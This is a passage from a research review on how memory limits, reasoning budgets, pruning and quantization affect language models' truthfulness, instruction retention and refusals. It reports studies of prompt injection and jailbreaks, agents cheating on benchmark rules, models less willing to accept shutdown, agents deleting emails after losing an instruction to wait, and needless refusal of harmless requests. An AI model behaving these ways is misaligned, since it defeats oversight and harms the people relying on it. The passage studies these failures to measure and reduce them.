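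The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in a model. Components in earlier layers raised the likelihood of answering, and those in later layers lowered it, often by too little. A small classifier that used the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences did. The theorem doesn't rule out this improvement, because it applies to models that already use their memory perfectly and to methods that use only the final confidence. The questions tested whether a model detects missing information, which may differ from detecting that it has forgotten a fact.

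*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training also significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

In the largest models, storage may no longer be the main problem for reasonably well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly. The recall test was strict, since a model had to answer four differently worded questions, two of them asking about the fact in reverse.

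### Does training favour truth or only consistency?

So far, this section has assumed that the training data is true. Real text contains contradictions, and limited memory might help a model resolve them truthfully. If true statements follow a few rules while errors are all different, a model could save space by learning the rules and ignoring the errors. But a consistent set of falsehoods would be as easy to store as the truth.

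Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested this with step-by-step solutions to problems in arithmetic, factorization, equations and differentiation. Half the solutions were correct. In the random-error condition, each wrong solution contained its own plausible mistake. In the coherent-error condition, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as multiplying $a$ by $b-1$ instead of $b$. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on each mixture and compared the probabilities they gave to right and wrong solutions of the same problem.

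In the first version of the paper, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 83.1% of pairs after training with random errors. With coherent errors, models of every size stayed near 50%. These results seemed to show that training favours truth when errors are inconsistent.

In the revised version, Krestnikov identified a flaw in the comparison. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong answers 5%. The right answer wins every pairwise comparison, but it is no more likely than the wrong answers combined. Krestnikov therefore listed every error the program could have generated and measured the correct answer's share of the combined probability of the correct answer and those errors. A score of 50% would indicate no preference between the correct answer and the errors as a group.

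| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by correct answer | Random errors: share of probability | Coherent errors: share of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 79.5% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 86.2% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 87.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 88.3% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

Most of the apparent preference for truth disappears in a harder set of problems, where each one appeared with both a right and a wrong solution. The largest of these models preferred the right solution 59.0% of the time, and the smaller ones did so less than 50% of the time.

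A further experiment varied whether the model could predict the error. The false answers to a multiplication problem were off by different amounts, but in one version a digit in the problem determined the amount. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% with unpredictable errors and 43.4% with predictable ones. The difference persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer still ranked above the false answer determined by the digit, so the low share may reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a preference for the false system.

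These results contradict the claim that training favours truth as such, but they support a weaker form of the claim that it favours consistency. The models modestly preferred the truth to unpredictable falsehoods, but they didn't filter out consistent or predictable ones. Krestnikov withdrew the stronger claim that this preference grows with the space needed to describe the falsehoods.

There is also no sign that tighter memory makes a model more truthful. The smallest models show the weakest preference for correct answers, when they should show the strongest if tighter memory helped. However, the corrected measure understates this preference in small models, because they spread probability over wrong answers when they can't do the calculation. In one control, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any false answers gave the correct answer only 64% of the probability, so the measure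 could miss a weak preference.

The frequency of the false rule mattered much more. When it accounted for 60% of the solutions, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. When it accounted for 80%, the model did so in 90% of pairs. An ideal learner would behave similarly, since a rule that predicts many training examples is worth storing whether or not it is true. These were small models trained mainly on artificial mathematics, so the percentages may not apply to commercial models.

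### Truthfulness after pruning

Pruning could reduce truthfulness by removing facts or by damaging whatever a model uses to tell true statements from false ones. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the second effect in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*. They fed models simple statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and trained small classifiers to judge from the models' internal activity whether each statement was true. They then tested the classifiers on topics that were not in the training data.

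They also tried to protect this ability with a pruning method called TPLO. It removes half of the weights, as their Wanda baseline does, but takes fewer from the middle layers, where true and false statements look most different. A simpler version that relied only on this difference did slightly worse than Wanda, so TPLO decides what share of the weights to remove from the early layers with an existing method that protects layers containing unusually important weights.

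The results for Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary web text as calibration data, include TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions:

| Measure | Unpruned | Wanda | TPLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, simple classifier | 90.1% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| True or false, most accurate classifier | 93.2% | 85.6% | 87.9% |
| TruthfulQA, best answer chosen | 38.6% | 29.2% | 29.5% |
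| TruthfulQA, written answers judged truthful | 60.1% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 76.2% | 65.4% | 66.8% |

TPLO recovered about a quarter to a third of the lost accuracy in the classifiers and two-fifths of the lost truthfulness in written answers, but almost none of the loss in multiple choice. Adding expanded TruthfulQA passages to the calibration data raised the two TruthfulQA scores to 30.8% and 57.9%. But those passages contained the benchmark's questions and correct answers, so the gain may not carry over to other questions.

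Fu and colleagues found similar declines in two other models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. But truthfulness doesn't seem to have been especially fragile, because common sense suffered too. The classifier results are also ambiguous, because a model that has lost the information about where Bhopal is can't represent the statement about it as true, even if its general ability to separate truth from falsehood is intact. Testing only statements whose facts the pruned model can still recall would help to distinguish lost knowledge from damage to that ability.

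## What gives way when time or working memory is short?

A model can fail even with its weights intact because it has too little time or text to work with. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps, called reasoning tokens, before they answer. Each token takes another pass through the network, which can use the earlier steps, so more tokens allow a longer calculation.

Developers can limit a model's reasoning with a token budget, which caps how much it may write, or with an effort setting, such as "low" or "high", which guides how much it reasons without fixing the length. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

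### Do hard problems get more effort?

At a single effort setting, a model can write more on some problems than on others. It continues until it produces a marker that ends its reasoning, and training that rewards correct answers probably teaches it to continue while a problem is unsolved. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two open OpenAI models generally used more tokens on harder arithmetic at low, medium and high effort. *GIM* (2026) reports that average token use across many models rose roughly exponentially with question difficulty.

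A model can use fewer tokens on very hard problems than on easier ones. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counted tokens in failed attempts at mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.6 used about 102,000 on the easiest level and 74,000 on the hardest, perhaps because it abandoned each approach sooner. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) similarly distinguishes recognizing that a problem is difficult from continuing to work on it.

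Several problems may also have to share one token budget. An ideal solver would then spend each token where it raised the expected score most, as the weather service did when it divided its bits among the towns. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Seven models saw all the questions and their point values at the start and could answer in any order. The table gives the average correlation between the tokens spent on a question and three of its properties, where 0 means no relationship.

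| Tokens spent, correlated with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran out of tokens. In the 20-question exams, five of them did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the questions worth the most.

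So under a shared budget, the material that came last lost out, regardless of its value. This could hurt checking, which usually comes after solving, but there is little direct evidence on whether models drop their checks first when tokens are short.

### Which tasks lose most?

Long calculations seem to suffer most. In *Broken Chains* (2026), OpenAI, Grok and DeepSeek models scored only 3% to 10% on a set of competition mathematics problems when they could not write out their reasoning, though a Gemini model still scored 50%. Li's tests showed that factual recall depends much less on reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no significant change with more reasoning effort on two sets of questions about what other people know or believe.

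Cutting a model's reasoning short can be worse than not letting it reason at all. In one comparison in *Broken Chains*, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% without written reasoning and 17% when its reasoning was cut off at half its usual length. Grok still scored 80% to 90% with only 30% of its usual tokens, so the damage varies a lot between models.

Some of this damage comes from having to answer abruptly. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gave unfinished reasoning to a separate, fast-answering model. This second model was more accurate than the original model was when it had to answer immediately, by 8.4 percentage points when the reasoning was cut off after 500 tokens and by 3.2 after 2,000. The unfinished text may have contained information that the original model failed to use, although the second model may also have been better at the questions.

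Low effort may reduce a model's success more when it can't test its work. In *SWE-Test* (2026), GLM-5.1 looked for software vulnerabilities. With feedback, it succeeded in 15 of 60 trials at low effort and 23 at high effort. Without feedback, it succeeded in 4 at low effort and 11 at high effort. The proportional loss was larger without feedback, but medium effort produced only 2 successes, fewer than low effort, and the numbers are too small to establish a trend.

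More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions with irrelevant details. For example, they might tell a model that you have an apple and an orange, add some probabilities, and ask how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. It also got worse at predicting students' grades, because it gave less weight to study hours and more to less useful details such as sleep. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high.

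Gema and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They requested different amounts of reasoning, and they also sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method can confuse cause and effect, since a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. With that method, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the hardest counting questions fell from 70% to 30% as answers got longer, but it didn't fall when the researchers requested longer reasoning. The evidence from Claude Opus 4 is stronger because the results appeared with both methods.

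Models sometimes do best at medium effort. In *PerspectiveGap* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to write instructions for other AI agents. It passed 63.3% of the 30 scenarios at medium effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort, a difference of only three scenarios.

### Manipulation and refusal

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning makes models harder to manipulate. They used o1-preview and o1-mini and didn't train either model against the attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. In another, a web page contained hidden instructions.

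For tasks like these, where the rule was clear, attacks usually succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The exceptions were at very low levels of reasoning, where attacks sometimes failed because the model couldn't work out the answer the attacker wanted.

More reasoning helped little when an automated attacker could reword harmful requests. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose, which made it unclear whether answering still broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to this ambiguity. Extra reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it doesn't settle what the rule should be.

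Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from 20 successes, so its uncertainty is roughly a fifth if the attempts were independent. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is probably real, but the differences among the middle three are too small to distinguish from chance.

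*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made them less robust when the attacker could see that reasoning. Longer reasoning probably gives a model more chances to write something it should withhold. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, so it may do little for a model with weak defences.

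Gema and colleagues found that irrelevant text misled Claude more as it reasoned for longer, which seems to conflict with the results of Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI. But Zaremba's team tested only OpenAI models, which resisted such distractions better than Claude in Gema's tests. The tasks also differed, because Zaremba's team told the models to ignore a marked passage, while Gema's counting questions required them to work out which text was irrelevant.

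Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. The researchers focused on this test because it had the clearest trend, and most of their other safety tests showed flat or noisy results. The test was multiple-choice, and a model's answers may not predict what it would do.

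Results from 2026 are mixed on whether more reasoning makes models safer. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that raising reasoning effort from low to high reduced the success rate of manipulation attempts on a GPT-5.6 model only from 19.4% to 17.6%. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models had to piece together a request's harmful purpose from scattered information. The open model GPT-oss-120b responded safely 72% of the time at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. But *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that turning on deep reasoning made open models less likely to refuse adversarial requests.

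The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In *RAPO* (2026), safety took up a larger share of the reasoning when models refused than when attacks succeeded, and that share shrank as the attacks became more complex. This is only a correlation, and a model that is going to refuse anyway may write more about safety. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) treats as an open question whether models can deliberate reliably about refusing.

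### Instructions lost in summaries

An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, can also run short of working memory. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. When an agent's record of its work approaches that limit, the software usually has the model summarize the record, then replaces the record with the summary, a process called compaction. Developers can also save memory by storing the model's internal record of the text in fewer bits, which carries a separate risk of weakening the model's refusals.

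Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined which instructions these summaries omit. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the models were told to keep constraints. Some of the increase may come from a change in the mix of models, since only some runs reached a tenth summary. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

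The researchers also looked at 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Summaries omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the instructions about what to build from the files it has already written, but the others may exist only in the deleted conversation.

Benchmark scores may not reflect this loss of rules. Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, didn't measurably change the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows. The loss of rules didn't explain the cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first summary.

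In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the effect on behaviour more directly by giving seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of trials. When Chen removed the rule from one model's summaries, violations rose to 60%, and putting it back returned them to zero.

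The increase averaged 50 percentage points for company rules and 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing private data. Models often follow the general norms without explicit instructions, so the reminder makes less difference. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which probably made the losses larger. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

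An instruction to wait seems especially easy to lose. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to delete nothing until told to. The agent complied at first, then deleted ten emails after a summary omitted the instruction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents working from summaries more often kept acting when they should have stopped. The cause could be missing information or poor use of what remained.

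### When can an agent safely forget?

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies rate-distortion theory to agents with a limited number of memory states. Histories that share a state lead to the same action. The paper measures distortion by how much worse the agent's decisions become, not by how poorly its memory describes the past.

Take a particular request, and let $\Delta(h,a)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ after history $h$ instead of the best action. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ can share a memory state with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ in either case if and only if

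$$\min_a \max\{\Delta(h,a),\,\Delta(h',a)\} \le \varepsilon.$$

In other words, some single action must be nearly best after both. The histories may otherwise have nothing in common.

Suppose a user tells an agent to keep tidying an inbox. In 1% of cases, the user has earlier told the agent not to delete anything without confirmation.

| Earlier conversation | Share of cases | Loss if the agent deletes | Loss if it asks first |
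|---|---|---|---|
| No such instruction | 99% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Instruction to wait | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Average loss | | 0.01 | 0.099 |
| Worst loss | | 1 | 0.1 |

If the agent minimizes average loss, forgetting the instruction adds only 0.01 to that loss, because deleting is the right action in 99% of cases. The agent will forget the instruction and delete the emails if using the same memory for something else would reduce average loss by more than 0.01.

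Minimizing the worst loss protects the user. If the limit on that loss is below 0.1, the agent must remember whether the user gave the instruction. With a limit of 0.1 or more, it can forget, but it must then ask first every time. Minimizing the average loss can also protect the user if unwanted deletions are weighted about ten times as heavily, because asking first then becomes the better action to use in both cases.

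When memory is so short that the agent can't avoid a loss of 1 somewhere, the worst-case rule gives it no reason to keep its other instructions, because the worst loss is 1 whatever else it forgets.

Someone must also know the losses. The paper's method, DeMem, learns them and separates two histories only when the data establish that they need different actions. In its theoretical form, it tries every action in every situation many times, which by the paper's formula would mean more than a hundred unwanted deletions in the inbox example. The version for language models uses a simpler test of whether answers conflict, but it could miss a conflict that has never come up.

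The theory also lets the agent choose a memory state after it sees the request, but a summary has to be written before the next request is known. If an instruction matters to only one later request in a hundred, it will seldom seem worth keeping.

DeMem scored 91.1% on questions about long conversations, against 88.8% for the next-best method, but the results varied by about 4 points between runs. These benchmarks didn't test whether DeMem preserves rare safety instructions.

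Chen's remedy avoids the trade-off by keeping rules out of the summary and reinserting them word for word after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, while the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. The remedy works only for rules that someone has identified in advance and can state explicitly.

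## Does shrinking a model damage safety before ability?

Shrinking a model sometimes damages its safety before its ability. Storing the weights in 8 bits usually leaves both nearly intact. At 4 bits, some models refuse far fewer harmful requests while their other scores barely change, and others refuse as many as before or more. Heavy pruning and very low precision tend to damage ability at least as much as safety. Studies disagree partly because they count refusals differently and because a badly damaged model can look safe.

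### What the tests measure

The most common safety test gives a model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. Other tests check whether the model needlessly refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Bias tests check whether it favours stereotypes, and privacy tests check whether it reveals or mishandles personal information. Robustness tests check whether typing errors or unfamiliar kinds of input worsen its answers.

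Refusal rates for unsafe and benign prompts need to be read together. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from small models, and refusal of unsafe prompts fell in every model family, from 66–97% to 29–51%. But the original Qwen model refused 51% of benign prompts as well as 97% of unsafe ones. After pruning and some retraining without safety examples, it refused 6% of benign prompts and 50% of unsafe ones, so the gap between the two rates only narrowed from 46 points to 44. The model seems to have become less likely to refuse prompts in general, rather than much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

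### Lost refusals and net losses

Some studies count only lost refusals, which are requests that the original model refuses but the shrunken one answers. The overall refusal rate also reflects requests that only the shrunken model refuses.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 8-bit copies, using a test designed to make refusing difficult. An 8-bit copy is almost the same model, yet an AI judge changed its verdict on 3% to 10% of the replies. The changes went both ways, and the overall rate of harmful replies stayed about the same.

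Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave 100 harmful prompts to six models small enough to run on phones and other local devices. They searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot".

| Version | Prompts on which a model stopped refusing |
|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 1% to 8% |
| 4-bit weights | 2% to 10% |
| 10% pruned by magnitude | 0% to 9% |
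| 20% pruned by magnitude | 2% to 14% |

The paper concludes that shrinking systematically weakens refusal. But it also reports how often the outcome changed in either direction, and subtracting the refusals lost from that total gives the refusals gained. If both figures are shares of the same 100 prompts, the shrunken models gained more refusals than they lost in 12 of the 24 comparisons and lost more than they gained in six. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 5 refusals and gained 16. The keyword list also included "illegal" and "dangerous", which can easily appear in a harmful answer.

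A shrunken model that answers a request it used to refuse can still do harm, even if it now refuses others. But if it gains about as many refusals as it loses, its behavior has changed without becoming less safe overall.

### Putting safety and ability on one scale

We can say that safety goes "before" ability only if we can compare the two losses. A 10-point fall in refusals and a 3% rise in perplexity are in different units, so neither is obviously larger. Von Rad and colleagues put safety and ability on one scale by expressing each score as a percentage of its original value, but guessing inflates the knowledge score, and a model that writes nonsense may keep its whole safety score.

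Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, used a stricter rule. A quantized model counted as a hidden danger if its text quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10. The study tested 45 quantized versions of six models, none with much more than 7 billion parameters. Nine versions met the rule, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points.

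Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions quantized to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. The other versions used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. With GGUF at 4 to 8 bits, the refusal rate, as measured by the AI judge, never changed by more than 3 points. At 2 or 3 bits, two of the 12 versions met the rule.

This is the strongest evidence that safety can decline before ability, but the quality measure is a weak test of ability because it compares a model's text with reference answers. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by 68 points while quality rose by 8.5. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so something else, such as the format of the prompts, may have differed between the versions. Mislabelled replies are a less likely explanation, because a second AI judge confirmed every case.

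Kadadekar also paired each quality measure with each safety measure, making 36 pairs. In every pair, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. This result is not very informative, because with only six models, chance alone would produce mixed results for about 97% of the pairs.

### Damaged models that look safe

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned 10% to 60% of the weights from Llama 2 models and from versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. As the models' writing got worse, automatic classifiers rated it less toxic. After heavy magnitude pruning, toxicity fell almost to zero because the output was no longer language.

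Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem. On questions where the text made the right answer clear, pruning sharply reduced the models' accuracy and made their mistakes more stereotyped. Bias and ability therefore worsened together. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits changed accuracy and bias much less.

A similar distortion probably affects Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*. They tested pruned, quantized and distilled models on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, but not on refusal. The most damaged version of Llama-3.1-8B was one from which Wanda had removed two of every four neighbouring weights:

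| Score | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 81.3% | 59.6% |
| Privacy | 49.2% | 42.2% |
| Robustness | 71.6% | 47.3% |
| Fairness | 36.0% | 72.0% |
| Average | 59.5% | 55.3% |

The fairness score doubled while every other score fell. Part of the fairness score depends on whether a model expresses a preference on subjective questions, so a model that can't answer properly may seem impartial. Excluding fairness, the average score fell by nearly 18 points instead of 4.

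Quantization did much less damage. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, 4-bit versions scored within 2 points of the originals on average. Quantizing the 0.5-billion-parameter model with AWQ lowered its score by about 4 points. Lin and colleagues recommend quantizing a larger model instead of using a small one at full precision. At 4 bits, the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model take up less memory than those of the 0.5-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. When quantized with GPTQ, the larger model also scored about 10 points higher on the average that excludes fairness.

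### Pruned and distilled models

Von Rad and colleagues tested refusal as part of a safety score that combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), refusal of plainly harmful requests, and avoidance of needless refusal. The table shows how much of the original score each version kept.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% pruned, Wanda | 101% | 77% |
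| 50% pruned, SparseGPT | 101% | 78% |
| Two of every four weights removed, Wanda | 96% | 89% |
| Two of every four weights removed, SparseGPT | 99% | 92% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 98% | 93% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 84% | 87% |
| 8-bit, SmoothQuant | 102% | 96% |
| Distilled | 84% to 86% | 72% |

Llama clearly lost ability before safety. Wanda pruning cut its reasoning score by more than half but left its safety score intact. In Qwen, the same pruning cut the safety score by about a quarter, close to the loss in reasoning but much larger than the loss in knowledge.

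Qwen's safety score was higher when the method had to remove exactly two of every four weights, although this damaged its reasoning more. Perhaps a weaker model is less able to carry out the harmful requests it accepts.

Across all 17 combinations of model and method, the correlation between retained ability and retained safety was −0.04. Fairness and privacy correlated weakly with ability (0.36 and 0.33), while truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly (0.73 to 0.90). Seventeen combinations from two models are too few to rule out a moderate link between safety and ability. But a good ability score doesn't show that a shrunken model is still safe. GPTQ, for example, left Llama's knowledge score almost unchanged but cut its safety score by 16%.

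The distilled models did poorly on safety in both families, and the two distilled versions of Llama kept only 62% and 70% of their privacy score. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compared 32 models, also reports that distillation may systematically weaken safety. Lin and colleagues found slight improvements on all four measures when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a 7-billion-parameter one. Those measures didn't include refusal, and the smaller model was already finished before this training, so the findings may not conflict.

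### Two versions of the same model

Kaya also gave the three chat models 400 jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests didn't change, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. The two Qwen models showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts. In the separate test that made refusing difficult, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% at full precision, and the other two models stayed about the same.

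Quantization made one model refuse more and another easier to jailbreak. The loss of predictive accuracy did not predict these changes. Llama's predictions of ordinary replies worsened the least of the three models, but it changed the most on jailbreak prompts.

Kaya then tested whether random changes to the weights, matched in size to the rounding error, would have the same effect. They moved refusals up or down by a few points, and the average shift was close to zero. When Kaya scaled the real rounding error up or down, the change in behaviour grew or shrank nearly in proportion. The particular pattern of rounding errors seems to determine the direction of the change, so two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently.

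This may help explain why two studies disagree about AWQ's effect on Llama 3.2 3B. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ cut the model's refusals by 23 points. In Kaya's tests, an AWQ version behaved much like the original. The prompts also differed, since Kadadekar measured refusals of direct requests and Kaya used jailbreaks. In both studies, one widely used 4-bit GGUF format barely changed overall refusal.

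### Refusals and the attention cache

To save memory, developers round the numbers in a language model's KV cache as well as its weights. As the model reads, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the text and can take up most of the memory when the text is long.

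Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights alone and rounded only the cache. They tested 11 chat models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their main test used 520 harmful requests, and another used 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An AI classifier decided which replies were refusals. These are some of the results:

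| Model and cache precision | Perplexity | Original refusals lost | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 5.22 → 5.37 | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% | 7.2% → 6.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 5.30 → 6.66 | 20.1% | 91.9% → 74.6% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 6.43 → 30.96 | 1.7% | 93.1% → 96.3% | 7.6% → 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, 3-bit | 3.71 → 13.47 | 1.2% | 98.8% → 98.1% | 3.2% → 7.2% |
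| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 6.86 → 62.12 | 51.6% | 93.8% → 47.7% | 17.2% → 58.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 6.52 → 44,985 | 90.3% | 99.0% → 10.0% | 4.8% → 97.2% |

The paper's main example of a silent failure is Mistral-7B, whose perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits even though it answered 50 (15.2%) of the 328 harmful requests the original had refused. But the 4-bit version also refused about 44 requests that the original had answered, so its overall refusal rate across all 520 requests fell by just 1.2 points. At 4 bits, Mixtral answered 10.6% of the requests it had originally refused, but its overall refusal rate did not change. Both models became less predictable, with little or no net loss of safety.

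Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a model losing safety before ability. At 3 bits, its refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points on harmful requests and did not rise on harmless ones. However, its perplexity rose by about a quarter, which a careful developer would probably notice.

Llama-3.1-8B lost ability first. At 3 bits, its perplexity rose almost fivefold, while it refused slightly more harmful requests than before. It also refused four times as many harmless requests, so it kept refusing harmful ones partly because it had become less selective about what it refused.

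The largest loss of safety, in Qwen-2.5-7B, came with a complete loss of ability. The 4-bit version had a perplexity of 45,000, compared with about 150,000 for picking tokens at random from Qwen's vocabulary. At 6 bits, the model's perplexity was already 1,803, and its success at following precise instructions had dropped from 69.5% to 16.8%. The classifier counted the 4-bit version as refusing nearly every harmless request while complying with most harmful ones, which suggests that many of its replies made little sense.

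The human check doesn't fully settle this. Two people labelled 200 replies from four models, counting nonsense as a refusal. The paper reports nearly the same loss for Qwen under their labels, 90.5%. But it reports a human-checked loss of 1.0% for Llama, which would require about 100 original refusals from that model alone, more than the sample could contain. It's unclear how the researchers calculated these rates.

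At 2 bits, all 11 models lost at least half of their refusals. Perplexity rose about tenfold or more, and the models refused between 48% and 99% of the harmless requests.

Rounding can also do more damage in practice than in simulation. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache. In vLLM, a program that many companies use to run language models, it lost 30.3% with one 8-bit cache format and 7.1% with a more precise one.

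### Why some caches are fragile

Each position in a key or value is called a channel. A few outlier channels have a much wider range of values than the rest. If a whole layer shares one rounding scale, the channel with the widest range determines the step size.

Suppose the values in an outlier channel span 70 units, and those in a channel that matters for refusal span 7. If the two channels share a 3-bit scale, it has eight levels, 10 units apart. The outlier channel can use all eight, but the narrow channel's values round to only one or two, so nearly all its information is lost. With its own scale, the narrow channel would have levels 1 unit apart.

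Separate scales should therefore rescue refusals that depend on narrow channels. They should help much less if refusal depends on the outliers, which already get most of the levels. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou derive the share of squared error that separate scales would remove:

$$1-\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{c\in S} R_c^2}{R^2}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of channels that matter for safety, $R_c$ is the range of channel $c$, and $R$ is the widest range in the layer. In the example, separate scales remove $1-(7/70)^2$, or 99%, of the narrow channel's error. For a channel whose range is 90% of the widest, they remove only 19%.

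The same idea could explain why perplexity sometimes doesn't reflect the damage. Perplexity depends on activity across all channels, while refusal may depend on a few directions that carry little of that activity. The paper estimates that these directions are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding, assuming they carry far less activity than average. It supports this estimate with Mistral-7B, which had only a tiny net loss of refusals.

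### A test with 20 prompts

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou turned this explanation into a diagnostic called Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR. They round the cache of one layer at a time, find the layer where this costs the most refusals, and compare a shared scale with separate scales there:

$$\text{PCR} = 1-\frac{\text{refusals lost with separate scales}}{\text{refusals lost with a shared scale}}.$$

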